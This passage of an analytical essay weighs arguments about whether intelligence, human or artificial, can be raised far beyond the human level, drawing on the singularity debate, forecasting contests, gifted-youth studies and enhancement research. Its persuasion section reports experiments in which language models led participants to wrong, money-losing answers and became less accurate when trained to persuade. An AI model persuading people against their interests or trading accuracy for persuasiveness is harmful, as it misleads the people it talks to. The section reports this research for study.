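Walsh suspects that intelligence also has limits that emerge from the complexity of a mind and so can't be worked out from physics. He sees no reason to think that people are near such a limit, but also "little reason why any such limits are necessarily far beyond our own intelligence". His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. But this estimate comes from a correlation across primates in which group size rises with brain size, so it gives little reason to think that larger minds would have the same limit.

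Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that the limits may be too far away to matter in practice. He had considered the limits seriously, and his earlier paper, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), makes many of the same points as Walsh. He also suggested that physical constants might be changing, perhaps faster than intelligence improves, but this speculation adds little to his case.

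The hardware figures support Yampolskiy, since the energy limit leaves room for machines with billions of times the brain's signalling capacity. But they don't show how intelligent such a machine would be, so Walsh's doubt has some force. The distance to the limit also varies from task to task. Yampolskiy's earlier paper mentions checkers (draughts), which a computer has solved completely, so no mind can play it better. In chess, however, the best human players turned out to be far below what was possible.

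Walsh doesn't explain why a general limit on intelligence would lie just above the human level, but Yampolskiy doesn't estimate where the limit is.

### Hanson and More in 1998

Gains in intelligence can shrink even without a known upper limit. In the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, Hanson described a scenario he thought some people had in mind, in which an engineer makes itself 1 percent smarter, then does it again a little faster because it is now smarter. This leads to an explosion only if each improvement is as hard as the last, and Hanson expected improvements to get harder as engineers used up the easiest ones. He pointed out that schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so further schooling eventually adds less. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, but Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, hadn't sped up, because chips had also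 become harder to design.

Hanson also distinguished a higher level of output from faster growth. If everybody could suddenly calculate twice as fast, the economy would produce more, but it would not necessarily grow faster afterwards.

Max More doubted that machines could easily take the first step beyond the human level. He argued that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to make people smarter with it, so he saw no reason why machines at that level should do better. He thought major gains might take years, decades or even centuries, and he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". Unlike Hanson, he thought further steps should become easier once superintelligence existed.

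More overlooks how hard it is to experiment on brains. A cognitive scientist with a promising idea about memory can't build it into anyone's brain, whereas a programmer can try several versions of an idea in an afternoon. Hanson's point about chips is stronger, because chip designers did use each generation of computers to design the next.

Yampolskiy replies to such arguments that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity. This is true, but the gains may take too many generations to matter in practice.

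### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machines near the human level would grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude ahead of us. In one of Bostrom's models of such growth, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level.

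His first reason is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, since growth that looks explosive often slows down. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is about 8 billion.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, after adjusting for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and Moore's law continued only because companies used far more money and labour.

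These figures also give some support to those who expect large gains. An eighteenfold increase in research over 43 years is about 7 percent a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 41 percent a year. If the chips had done the research themselves, and twice as many transistors had done twice as much research, the supply of research would have grown much faster than its difficulty. Thorstad is right that ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, whoever works on it, so AI researchers would have the same trouble. But there could be many more of them every year, and in Ord's growth equation the outcome depends on whether the growth in research outweighs the growth in difficulty.

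Thorstad's next reason is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, as waiting for experiments slows research. Physical constraints make some bottlenecks hard to remove. The smallest transistors are about ten times the width of an atom, chips overheat if too much power runs through them, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. He expects self-improving AI to run into similar constraints.

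His last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

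Calling a gain linear can make it sound smaller than it is, however. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing adds 200 points to a chess program's Elo rating. A hundredfold increase then adds 400 points, which multiplies the program's odds against a given opponent by ten. If computing grows exponentially, the rating rises linearly, but the odds grow exponentially. Thorstad is still right that the odds grow more slowly than computing.

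Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's use of Turing as evidence for the proportionality thesis. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made, so his success is weak evidence about later returns. Thorstad suggests that many people more intelligent than Turing were much worse at designing computers.

Thorstad's five reasons make endless acceleration look unlikely. They don't show when growth would slow, and he doesn't claim that superintelligence is physically impossible. Someone could accept all five and still expect machines to get well past the human level before growth slows.

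### A weaker hypothesis

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use this gap in their reply, *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a strong singularity hypothesis, which requires the sustained, accelerating growth that Thorstad disputes, from a weak one, which requires only a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety.

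Von Foerster's population curve was badly wrong about 2026, but the world's population did rise from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and people had to deal with the consequences. Similarly, AI that improved a thousandfold and then levelled off would fall short of the strong hypothesis but could still change the world.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong hypothesis with data on how fast algorithms improve. The important figure is how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If it is more than one, progress can speed itself up. For linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, the 90 percent range is 0.82 to 2.42. Because this range includes values below one, the data are also compatible with Thorstad's view.

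This distinction makes the middle view easier to hold, because one can expect both a burst of progress and an end to it. But the view then offers little reassurance unless the burst ends early.

### Tasks that people may already do nearly perfectly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to increase indefinitely, but in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) they doubt that this would leave people far behind. They think the main weakness of human thought is its slowness, which matters in chess but not in most work. They say that many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", the rate of mistakes that nobody could avoid because the outcome depends partly on chance, and that people are already close to it.

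Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster would say 70 percent and have an average error of 0.21. Someone who said 60 percent would have an average error of 0.22. Chance accounts for 0.21 of that 0.22, so greater intelligence could remove very little of the error.

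On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

They generally compare AI with people who are using AI, and deny that AI could be more intelligent than those people in any useful sense. This is true almost by definition, since a person can always copy the machine's answer, so the comparison is informative only if the person adds something. They accept that in chess a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. Genewein and colleagues notice the same difficulty with this comparison, because people could "match" a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it.

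Speed may also matter in more kinds of work than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted project that translated 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. A team of programmers could have done the same work, but it would have taken them longer.

### The forecasting results

The forecasting website Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the table, a score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots were less accurate. The first four rows come from Metaculus, and the last comes from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026).

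| Period | Bots' score against professionals | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| May to August 2026 | −0.26 | A statistical tie |

A score of −20 means the professionals typically gave about 22 percent more probability to what happened, for example 61 percent when the bots gave 50 percent. This advantage had almost vanished by summer 2026. Wilson reports a similarly small gap for spring 2026, when 173 bots took part in a Metaculus tournament with 297 scored questions.

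Machines have also moved up the rankings in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot combining a general-purpose language model with a news search came 37th out of 551 in summer 2025, and another came 33rd out of 1,130 in spring 2026. Specialised systems did better. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI from the company Preseen came third in the last cup before the summer, behind two people. In September 2026 AI systems took first and second place, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

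The cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. If every question were like the one with the 70 percent chance, it would take about 340 questions to distinguish the perfect forecaster reliably from the one who says 60 percent. The comparison between teams is better evidence, and it ended in a tie.

The prediction about forecasting has held up so far, and another test, ForecastBench, gives it some support. *The copier line* finds that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. This would make sense if little avoidable error remained, though noise could also hide a small advantage.

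But the bots reached this tie after improving very rapidly. If irreducible error limits both teams, the bots should stay roughly level with the professionals. If the bots were only passing the human level while still improving, they should soon have a clear lead.

Even a small lead in forecasting accuracy could be valuable. Someone who knows that an event has a 70 percent chance when the market price implies 60 percent can bet a suitable fraction of their money on it. After 100 separate bets like this, they would typically have almost nine times the money they started with. A forecaster close to the limit of accuracy can therefore still lose badly to one who is slightly closer.

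### The persuasion experiments

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that most tests of AI persuasion require too little of the people being persuaded. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others had to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without AI persuasion. Neither test shows much about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

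*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) tested persuasion in an online quiz with more than 1,200 participants. Players earned money for correct answers. Each player chatted with a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Players chose the answer the model argued for about 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the human persuaders. The model was more persuasive for both right and wrong answers, and players who followed it to a wrong answer lost money.

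This result is evidence against the idea that ordinary people are already as persuasive as anyone could be. But the stakes were low, the persuaders weren't trained professionals, and the players didn't know they were acting against their own interests. The result doesn't show what would happen with a skilled negotiator or with someone's life savings at stake.

Larger models don't seem to be much more persuasive, at least in short messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues showed messages from 24 models of very different sizes to 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on the subject, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

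The results were different when models held conversations with people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models with 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Both mattered more than the size of the model. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

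A gain of 51 percent is hard to reconcile with the idea that persuasion was already near its limit, but the experiment measured what people said they believed, and they had nothing at stake. The prediction about serious self-harm may stay untested, since no ethical experimenter would try to talk participants into ruining themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor would not give up their wider view if either prediction failed. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the core of that view is an account of how technology affects society, not any specific impact. But the two predictions are their most direct evidence that more intelligence would add little. They also chose two tasks in which chance and other people's choices matter a great deal. Mathematics and most engineering have no irreducible error of this kind, so progress in those fields could continue long after forecasting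 had reached its limit.

### Where the three answers part

People on all three sides can accept most of these limits. They disagree about what evidence closer to the human level will show, starting with the differences among people. If the most able people achieve far more than others whose brains are much the same size and design, small changes to a mind can bring large gains. If extra ability brings smaller advantages towards the top, the middle view looks better. If outstanding people each excel only in their own field, there may be no general ability to raise.

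They also disagree about what methods such as training, drugs and genetic selection can do for people who are already healthy and well educated. The optimists expect at least one of these methods to raise general ability, and to keep working beyond the best human level. Those who hold the middle view expect real gains that shrink as people approach the top of the human range. Those who think there is no general ability to raise expect people to improve only in the skills they practise.

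The remaining disagreement is whether machines slow down when they reach the human range. If they pass the best people in one field after another without slowing, defenders of the middle view will have to place the ceiling higher. If they slow down there even after developers stop relying on human examples and judges, the cause must be something more general than that reliance.

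## What differences among people and species show

Albert Einstein's brain weighed about 1,230 grams, less than the average man's. It had the same parts and kinds of cell as anyone else's, yet Einstein changed physics with papers that most people can't follow. Optimists about enhancement take comparisons like this as evidence that small changes to a mind can bring large gains. If so little physical difference separates an ordinary person from an Einstein, another change of the same size might produce a mind well beyond any human's.

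This argument could fail because high ability matters less to achievement than Einstein's example suggests, or because nobody can extend the physical difference.

### Fifty years of following gifted children

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. He looked for gifted children by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, which is meant for students about to finish high school. He used a harder test because children in the top 1 percent and those in the top 1 in 10,000 would both get nearly everything right on a test made for their own age. Researchers have followed the children ever since.

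*The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Maturity* (Kell and Lubinski, 2014) describes 2,329 participants from the top 1 percent, divided into quarters by their scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, researchers counted who had a doctorate, a scientific publication, a literary publication, a patent or an income in the top 5 percent. The odds of each were between 2.3 and 5 times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom quarter. Tripling the odds would raise a rate of 10 percent, for example, to 25 percent.

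The study also included 320 people from the top one in 10,000. By age 38, 44 percent of them had doctorates and 15 percent had patents, compared with about 2 percent and 1 percent of all Americans. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports similar figures for 259 equally able children whom Duke University had identified. Of these, 37 percent earned doctorates and 9 percent earned patents.

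These figures allow a rough check on whether the returns to ability shrink towards the top. About 23 percent of people in the top 1 percent of ability have doctorates. If ability follows a bell curve, the top 1 percent average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top one in 10,000 average about 4. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies the odds of a doctorate by about 2.7 between the general population and the top 1 percent, and by about 2.1 between the top 1 percent and the top one in 10,000. The slowdown is modest, and a doctorate is too easy a target to separate the most able people from each other.

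The scores might partly reflect encouragement or good schools. Lubinski and Benbow say the pattern is similar among people with the same level of education from universities of similar standing, but that doesn't rule out advantages that began before age 13.

Some of these achievements depend on outperforming other people. However able people become, only 5 percent of them can be in the top 5 percent of earners. A sprinter who is 1 percent faster than everyone else wins every race, so judging speed by medals would greatly exaggerate the difference. Patents and publications are better evidence, but inventors and scientists also compete to be first. The study shows that differences in ability matter even among very able people, but it doesn't show how much more a better mind can do.

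The most able children had uneven abilities. Some who were in the top one in 10,000 at mathematics were only around the top 1 percent in verbal ability. These children were still very good at both, whereas people who deny that there is a general ability to raise might expect outstanding people to excel only in their own field. Some unevenness is expected, because choosing children for an extreme score on one test makes their other scores look worse by comparison. If mathematical and verbal scores have a correlation of 0.72, as Scott Alexander reported for the SAT, a child in the top one in 10,000 at mathematics should typically be about one in 450 verbally.

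Their particular strengths still influenced what they went on to do. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* concludes that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, and their pattern of abilities predicts the field they achieve it in. A test that measures too few abilities can miss talented people. In an earlier study, the psychologist Lewis Terman selected gifted Californian children with a largely verbal test, and Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who each later won a Nobel Prize in physics, both failed to pass it.

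### Do the benefits level off?

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good* found no level above which intelligence stopped helping people, and almost no sign that it ever did harm. Many people believe that it stops mattering above an IQ of about 120. The paper used data on 48,558 people from four representative American and British studies, the oldest of which began in 1957. People with higher scores in youth did better in most areas of work, education, health and social life. A curved relationship explained only about 0.1 percent more of the differences among people than a straight line did.

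A representative sample of that size has only about five people from the top one in 10,000, so it provides little evidence about the extreme. Lubinski and Benbow argue that researchers who thought they saw a threshold had used tests that were too easy, studied too few people, counted achievements that were too common, or not waited long enough. The precocious-youth study avoids these problems and shows no threshold either. But IQ only ranks people, so a straight line on the IQ scale doesn't prove that equal gains in ability bring equal benefits.

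A version of the threshold idea also exists for creativity. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, found that several of the studies supporting it were small and that they put the threshold in different places. Several larger studies found no threshold. But the link between ability and creative achievement is weak. In science the correlation is about 0.19, so test scores account for less than 4 percent of the differences in achievement. Much of this research relies on people's own reports of their achievements, which may hide a stronger link.

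The best evidence of levelling off comes from Sweden. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares the earnings of 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average scores rose with earnings up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, they stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in earnings. Ability also fails to explain why some high-status jobs have more prestige than others (Linköping University, 2023).

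These results show how able top earners are, not how much ability adds to pay. Suppose that every standard deviation of ability adds 20 percent to a person's pay, and that one person in 100, chosen at random, has a stroke of luck that multiplies their pay by ten. The top 1 percent of earners would then be the lucky ones, and their ability would be average, even though more ability raised pay at every level. The plateau is also in dispute. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds that the relationship gets steeper near the top, whether one looks at earnings by level of ability or at ability by level of earnings.

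### Brain size

Brain size explains a small part of why some people have more mental ability than others. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gave a correlation of about 0.33 between the two, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gave about 0.4, but both figures came from papers published in 2009 or earlier. Later studies found lower correlations. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found 0.24 in 2015 by combining studies of more than 8,000 people, and Gideon Nave and colleagues found 0.19 in 2019 among about 13,600 British adults.

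A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in test scores. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander mentions a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, which suggests a standard deviation of about 100. Each extra 100 cubic centimetres would then be associated with 3.6 more IQ points. Even if the whole correlation were causal, an average man would need another 1,250 cubic centimetres to gain 45 points from size alone, roughly doubling his brain volume.

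So brain size can't explain most of the difference between Einstein and other people, which may instead come from how neurons connect or how efficiently they work. This fits the optimists' view that small changes can have large effects, but researchers can't copy the difference until they identify it.

### Three times a chimpanzee

Chimpanzees offer a comparison beyond the human range. The table's volumes for chimpanzees and humans, and its last row, come from Slate Star Codex. The neuron counts are estimates by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues. The encephalization quotient measures brain size adjusted for body size.

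| | Mouse | Chimpanzee | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume (cubic centimetres) | About 0.4 | 275 to 500 | 1,050 to 1,500 |
| Neurons | About 70 million | About 28 billion | About 86 billion |
| Encephalization quotient | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with twigs, while people have built cities and walked on the Moon. If tripling the number of neurons made that difference, tripling it again might make a comparable one.

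But size can't be the only important difference between human and chimpanzee brains either. Extending the human trend down to a brain of 400 cubic centimetres predicts an IQ of just under 70. Most people with that score can hold a conversation, and many can read and have jobs, which no chimpanzee can do.

People have also had brains of about the modern size for at least 200,000 years, and for most of that time they lived by hunting and gathering. They reached the Moon after accumulating knowledge for thousands of years, while their brains changed little. This fits a possibility Yudkowsky raised, that the gap between chimpanzees and people comes mostly from the one-time gain of language.

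The size of the gap also depends on whether one compares ratios or differences. The encephalization quotient of chimpanzees is five times that of mice, and that of people is three times that of chimpanzees, so the gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio. The gap between chimpanzees and people is larger as a difference, at five points compared with two.

### Broken rocket cars

The argument from human variation assumes that the most able people have something extra that others could acquire. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, points out that they might just have less wrong with them. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which reach hundreds of miles an hour while others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which somebody could fix in an afternoon. But someone who has built an equally slow ordinary car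 may be two centuries of engineering away from building a rocket car.

Human brains could vary for the same reason. Every child is born with some new mutations, a few of them harmful. Natural selection removes harmful mutations slowly, so everyone carries some, and people who carry more tend to be less able. This would produce a wide range of ability even if the basic design were very hard to improve. The range would then show how easily a mind can be damaged, but little about how easily it can be improved. Grace was arguing against the idea that AI would pass through the human range almost instantly, but she still thinks AI far beyond human ability is likely.

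Her objection doesn't imply that the most intelligent living people are close to the limit, even for the human design. How close they are depends on how many harmful mutations people carry and how much each one lowers IQ. The two invented cases below both produce the usual standard deviation of 15 IQ points, if mutations occur independently and their effects add up.

| | Many small mutations | A few large ones |
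|---|---|---|
| Average number per person | 900 | 4 |
| Cost of each, in IQ points | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation across people | 15 | 15 |
| Share of people with none | Practically zero | 1.8% |
| Average person's gain if all were repaired | 450 points | 30 points |

If differences in intelligence come from a few large mutations, one person in 55 already has a perfect copy of the design, and repairing mutations would not raise anyone above those people. But nobody has ever come close to a perfect copy if the differences come from many small mutations. The figure of 450 points isn't a forecast, because the effects would surely stop adding up long before then and IQ has no meaning that far out. Still, if the small-mutation case is roughly right, even a species that varies only through damage could become much more intelligent than its best members are now.

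Alexander took up Grace's idea because he was puzzled that chess programs had taken decades to improve from the level of bad human players to that of the best. He thought mutations left too much unexplained. They might account for a range of human ability, but he found it hard to believe that the range was large compared with the gap between people and mice.

He considered whether people play chess with brains built for something else. He compared this to a child whose powerful computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft, and who has to build a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Good players might have better access to brainpower that everyone has, in which case people could gain a great deal without better brains. But people also vary widely at driving, which uses vision and movement, abilities the brain evolved to have. He also considered whether machines are superhuman at some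 parts of a task and poor at others, but he found it surprising that the average should fall in the human range so often.

His last suggestion combines the mutations with a much larger gap between people and animals. On an imaginary scale for all species, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Mutations could then pull people far below Einstein and still leave them far above any chimpanzee. Alexander reasons that if evolution went from 20 to 200 in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as the ancestors of whales grew enormous within a couple of million years.

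The numbers on his scale are invented, and he doesn't claim to have shown they are right. But this argument for large gains rests on how quickly human intelligence evolved, not on how much people vary, so Grace's objection doesn't apply to it.

### Why aren't people more intelligent already?

Evolution can also be evidence against the view that intelligence can be greatly increased. If greater intelligence were easy to produce and useful to have, natural selection should have produced it. Bostrom and Sandberg turn this argument into a test for proposed human enhancements. Anyone who proposes one has to explain why people haven't already evolved that way, and Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good answer.

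- **Changed trade-offs.** Evolution fitted people to a life of hunting and gathering. A trait that cost too much then may be worth having now.
- **Value discordance.** Evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and people want other things. Contraception is the clearest example of an improvement that evolution would never make.
- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Some improvements are out of evolution's reach. It can't make silicon chips, it can get stuck at a local peak, and it is slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years.

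If none of these applies, an enhancement that looks free probably has a hidden cost.

The brain is 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and 60 percent in newborns. An adult brain running on 20 watts needs about 410 kilocalories a day. If a drug or a genetic change raised that by 10 percent, a person would need 41 more kilocalories a day, which is less than half a banana. That could have mattered when food was scarce 50,000 years ago, but most people in rich countries today would never notice. Larger heads also used to make childbirth more dangerous, and Caesarean sections have reduced that danger. Bostrom and colleagues think that slightly more brain growth before birth or in infancy would pass the test, because these trade-offs have changed.

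Passing the test removes a reason to expect failure, but it doesn't show that the change would do much good. If the correlation between brain size and intelligence were entirely causal, a brain 10 percent larger would add about 5 IQ points. Doubling the brain might add 45 and would require another 410 kilocalories a day, which is easy enough to eat. A Caesarean section would get the larger head out, but the child would still have to carry it, and nobody knows whether a brain that size would work.

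Drugs that reduce the need for sleep do worse on the test. Cheap food would make sleep less necessary if people slept only to save energy, but sleep has other functions that scientists don't fully understand, so staying awake may cause harm that eating more can't prevent.

### Too much of a good thing

There is direct evidence of such trade-offs, and attention is the best example. A person working on a problem has to decide when to give up on one approach and try another. Suppose that changing approach takes 5 seconds, and that t seconds on one approach give a total benefit of 1 − e^(−0.6t), so that most of the benefit comes early. The average benefit per second is then

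(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

This is highest when t is about 2.9 seconds. Someone who gives up after 1 second gets 28 percent less than the maximum, and someone who persists for 10 seconds gets 36 percent less. A drug that made people persist longer would help the first person and hurt anyone who already persists for about 2.9 seconds.

Stimulants seem to act this way. Randall, Shneerson and File reported in 2005 that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only in people with lower IQs. In 2009 Martha Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamines before a test that required finding a link between unrelated words. Those who normally did badly improved, and those who normally did well got worse. Part of the 2009 result could be chance, since people who score very high or very low once usually score closer to average the next time.

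Other trade-offs are between abilities. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii had trouble recognising faces, because he remembered every passing expression and struggled to see what stayed the same.

If selection has already found the best balance between two abilities, raising one will do more harm by weakening the other than it does good. But "best" here means best for leaving descendants in the past. A person who would gladly give up some sense of smell for better mathematics can benefit from the trade, even if it would have meant fewer descendants in the past.

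Small departures from a balance also do much less harm than large ones, because the harm usually grows with the square of the distance. If moving a trait by one unit reduces fitness by 1 percent, moving it by a tenth of a unit reduces fitness by 0.01 percent, and moving it by five units by 25 percent. Trade-offs are therefore a serious objection to pushing a single trait far beyond the human range, but a weak one to modest improvements. Going that far would probably require changing many parts of the brain together so that they stay in balance.

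### What would settle it

Differences in human ability matter at least up to the top one in 10,000. But everyone in these studies has a brain of roughly the same size and layout, built from the same cells and running on about 20 watts, so comparing them can't show what a different design could do.

Genetics could decide between Grace's reading and the optimists' in humans. On Grace's reading, able people merely have less damage, so their genomes should contain fewer rare, harmful variants than other people's and little that is new. On the optimists' reading, able people have something extra, so they should carry helpful variants that most people lack, and others could gain by acquiring them.

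The number of variants matters as much as their kind. Geneticists have so far found a great many, each with a tiny effect, which looks more like the table's first column than its second. Intelligence could therefore go well beyond that of the most intelligent people alive, if the effects keep adding up in someone with nearly all the favourable variants. No such person has ever lived, so we can't tell from the existing range of human ability whether the effects would keep adding up.

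## How far human intelligence has been raised

No method has yet made anyone clearly more intelligent than the most intelligent people alive today. Schooling and treating nutritional deficiencies have raised many people's test scores within the human range. Brain training, drugs and electrical stimulation have done little for the intelligence of healthy people. Genetic methods are the most likely to take people past the top of the human range, but nobody has measured their effect on a living person's intelligence.

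### Schooling and iodine

Children who stay at school longer score higher on intelligence tests, but this may partly be because children with higher scores tend to stay longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined three kinds of study that separate cause from effect. Some compared people who had equal scores before their schooling diverged, some used new laws that kept a whole age group at school longer, and some compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school.

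Across 42 datasets and more than 600,000 people, three kinds of study estimated that an extra year of education raised scores by 1.2, 2.1 and 5.2 IQ points. The gains lasted into old age and appeared in every broad kind of ability studied. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob call education the most consistent and durable method yet found for raising intelligence.

It is less clear that education raises general ability, or g. In 2015 Ritchie and two colleagues studied 1,091 Scots who took one test at 11 and others at about 70. The results fitted best with education improving several specific skills directly, rather than by raising g. The new laws also mostly affected teenagers who would otherwise have left school, so their effects don't show what ten more years of study would do for someone with a doctorate.

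Nutrition has produced larger gains, but only in people who lacked a nutrient. A fetus needs iodine from its mother to make the thyroid hormones that guide brain growth. American companies began adding iodine to table salt in 1924, and the economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimated that this raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. Extra iodine does nothing for a child whose mother already gets enough, so it can correct a deficiency but can't raise intelligence above the existing human range.

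### A century of rising scores

Average IQ test scores rose throughout the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined results from almost 4 million people in 31 countries and found a rise of about 2.8 IQ points a decade between 1909 and 2013. Scores on unfamiliar problems rose roughly twice as fast as scores on knowledge and vocabulary.

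At that rate, an average person from 1910 would score about 72 on a test scored by the standards of 2010. Few people believe that half the population of 1910 was close to intellectually disabled. Flynn's explanation was that people had learned to think in abstract categories. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a person in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns marks is that both are mammals.

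Statistical work supports Flynn's doubts. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined five sets of scores from different generations and found that the tests had not measured the same thing in each generation. The gains were too uneven across the parts of the tests to come from a rise in g alone. Some of the gain is probably real, because health, diet and schooling all improved, but nobody knows how much of it.

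The rise also reached very able children. Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz found in 2011 that scores among the top 5 percent of American 12- and 13-year-olds had been rising for decades, especially in mathematics. This is some evidence against the idea that better conditions help only people who start out behind. But the tests were school-like, and higher scores at 12 or 13 don't show that the most able adults are more able than before.

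In some countries the trend has reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied the intelligence test that Norwegian men took before military service, and found that scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and fell for those born later. They found the same pattern when they compared brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so immigration or a change in which families have children can't explain it, and the cause must lie in something like schooling, media or the way people approach tests. Whatever raised scores therefore doesn't continue by itself.

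### Training

Most brain-training programs exercise working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. In a common exercise called the n-back, a person watches a series of symbols and judges whether each one matches the symbol shown a set number of steps earlier, such as three. The programs' designers hope that a better working memory will improve reasoning in general.

People get much better at working-memory exercises with practice. But when Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) combined 87 publications on this training, they found no convincing gain in reasoning, reading or arithmetic in studies where the comparison group was also given something to do. In an earlier experiment led by Adrian Owen, 11,430 people trained online for six weeks and improved at every task they practised, but not at other tasks, even closely related ones.

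An experiment from around 1980 helps explain why. A student known as S.F. spent more than 230 hours memorising strings of digits, and the number he could repeat back rose from 7 to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into running times, such as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds for a mile. With letters, which he couldn't turn into times, he managed only about six. Practice had made him better than almost anyone alive at one narrow task without increasing his working memory.

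### Stimulant drugs

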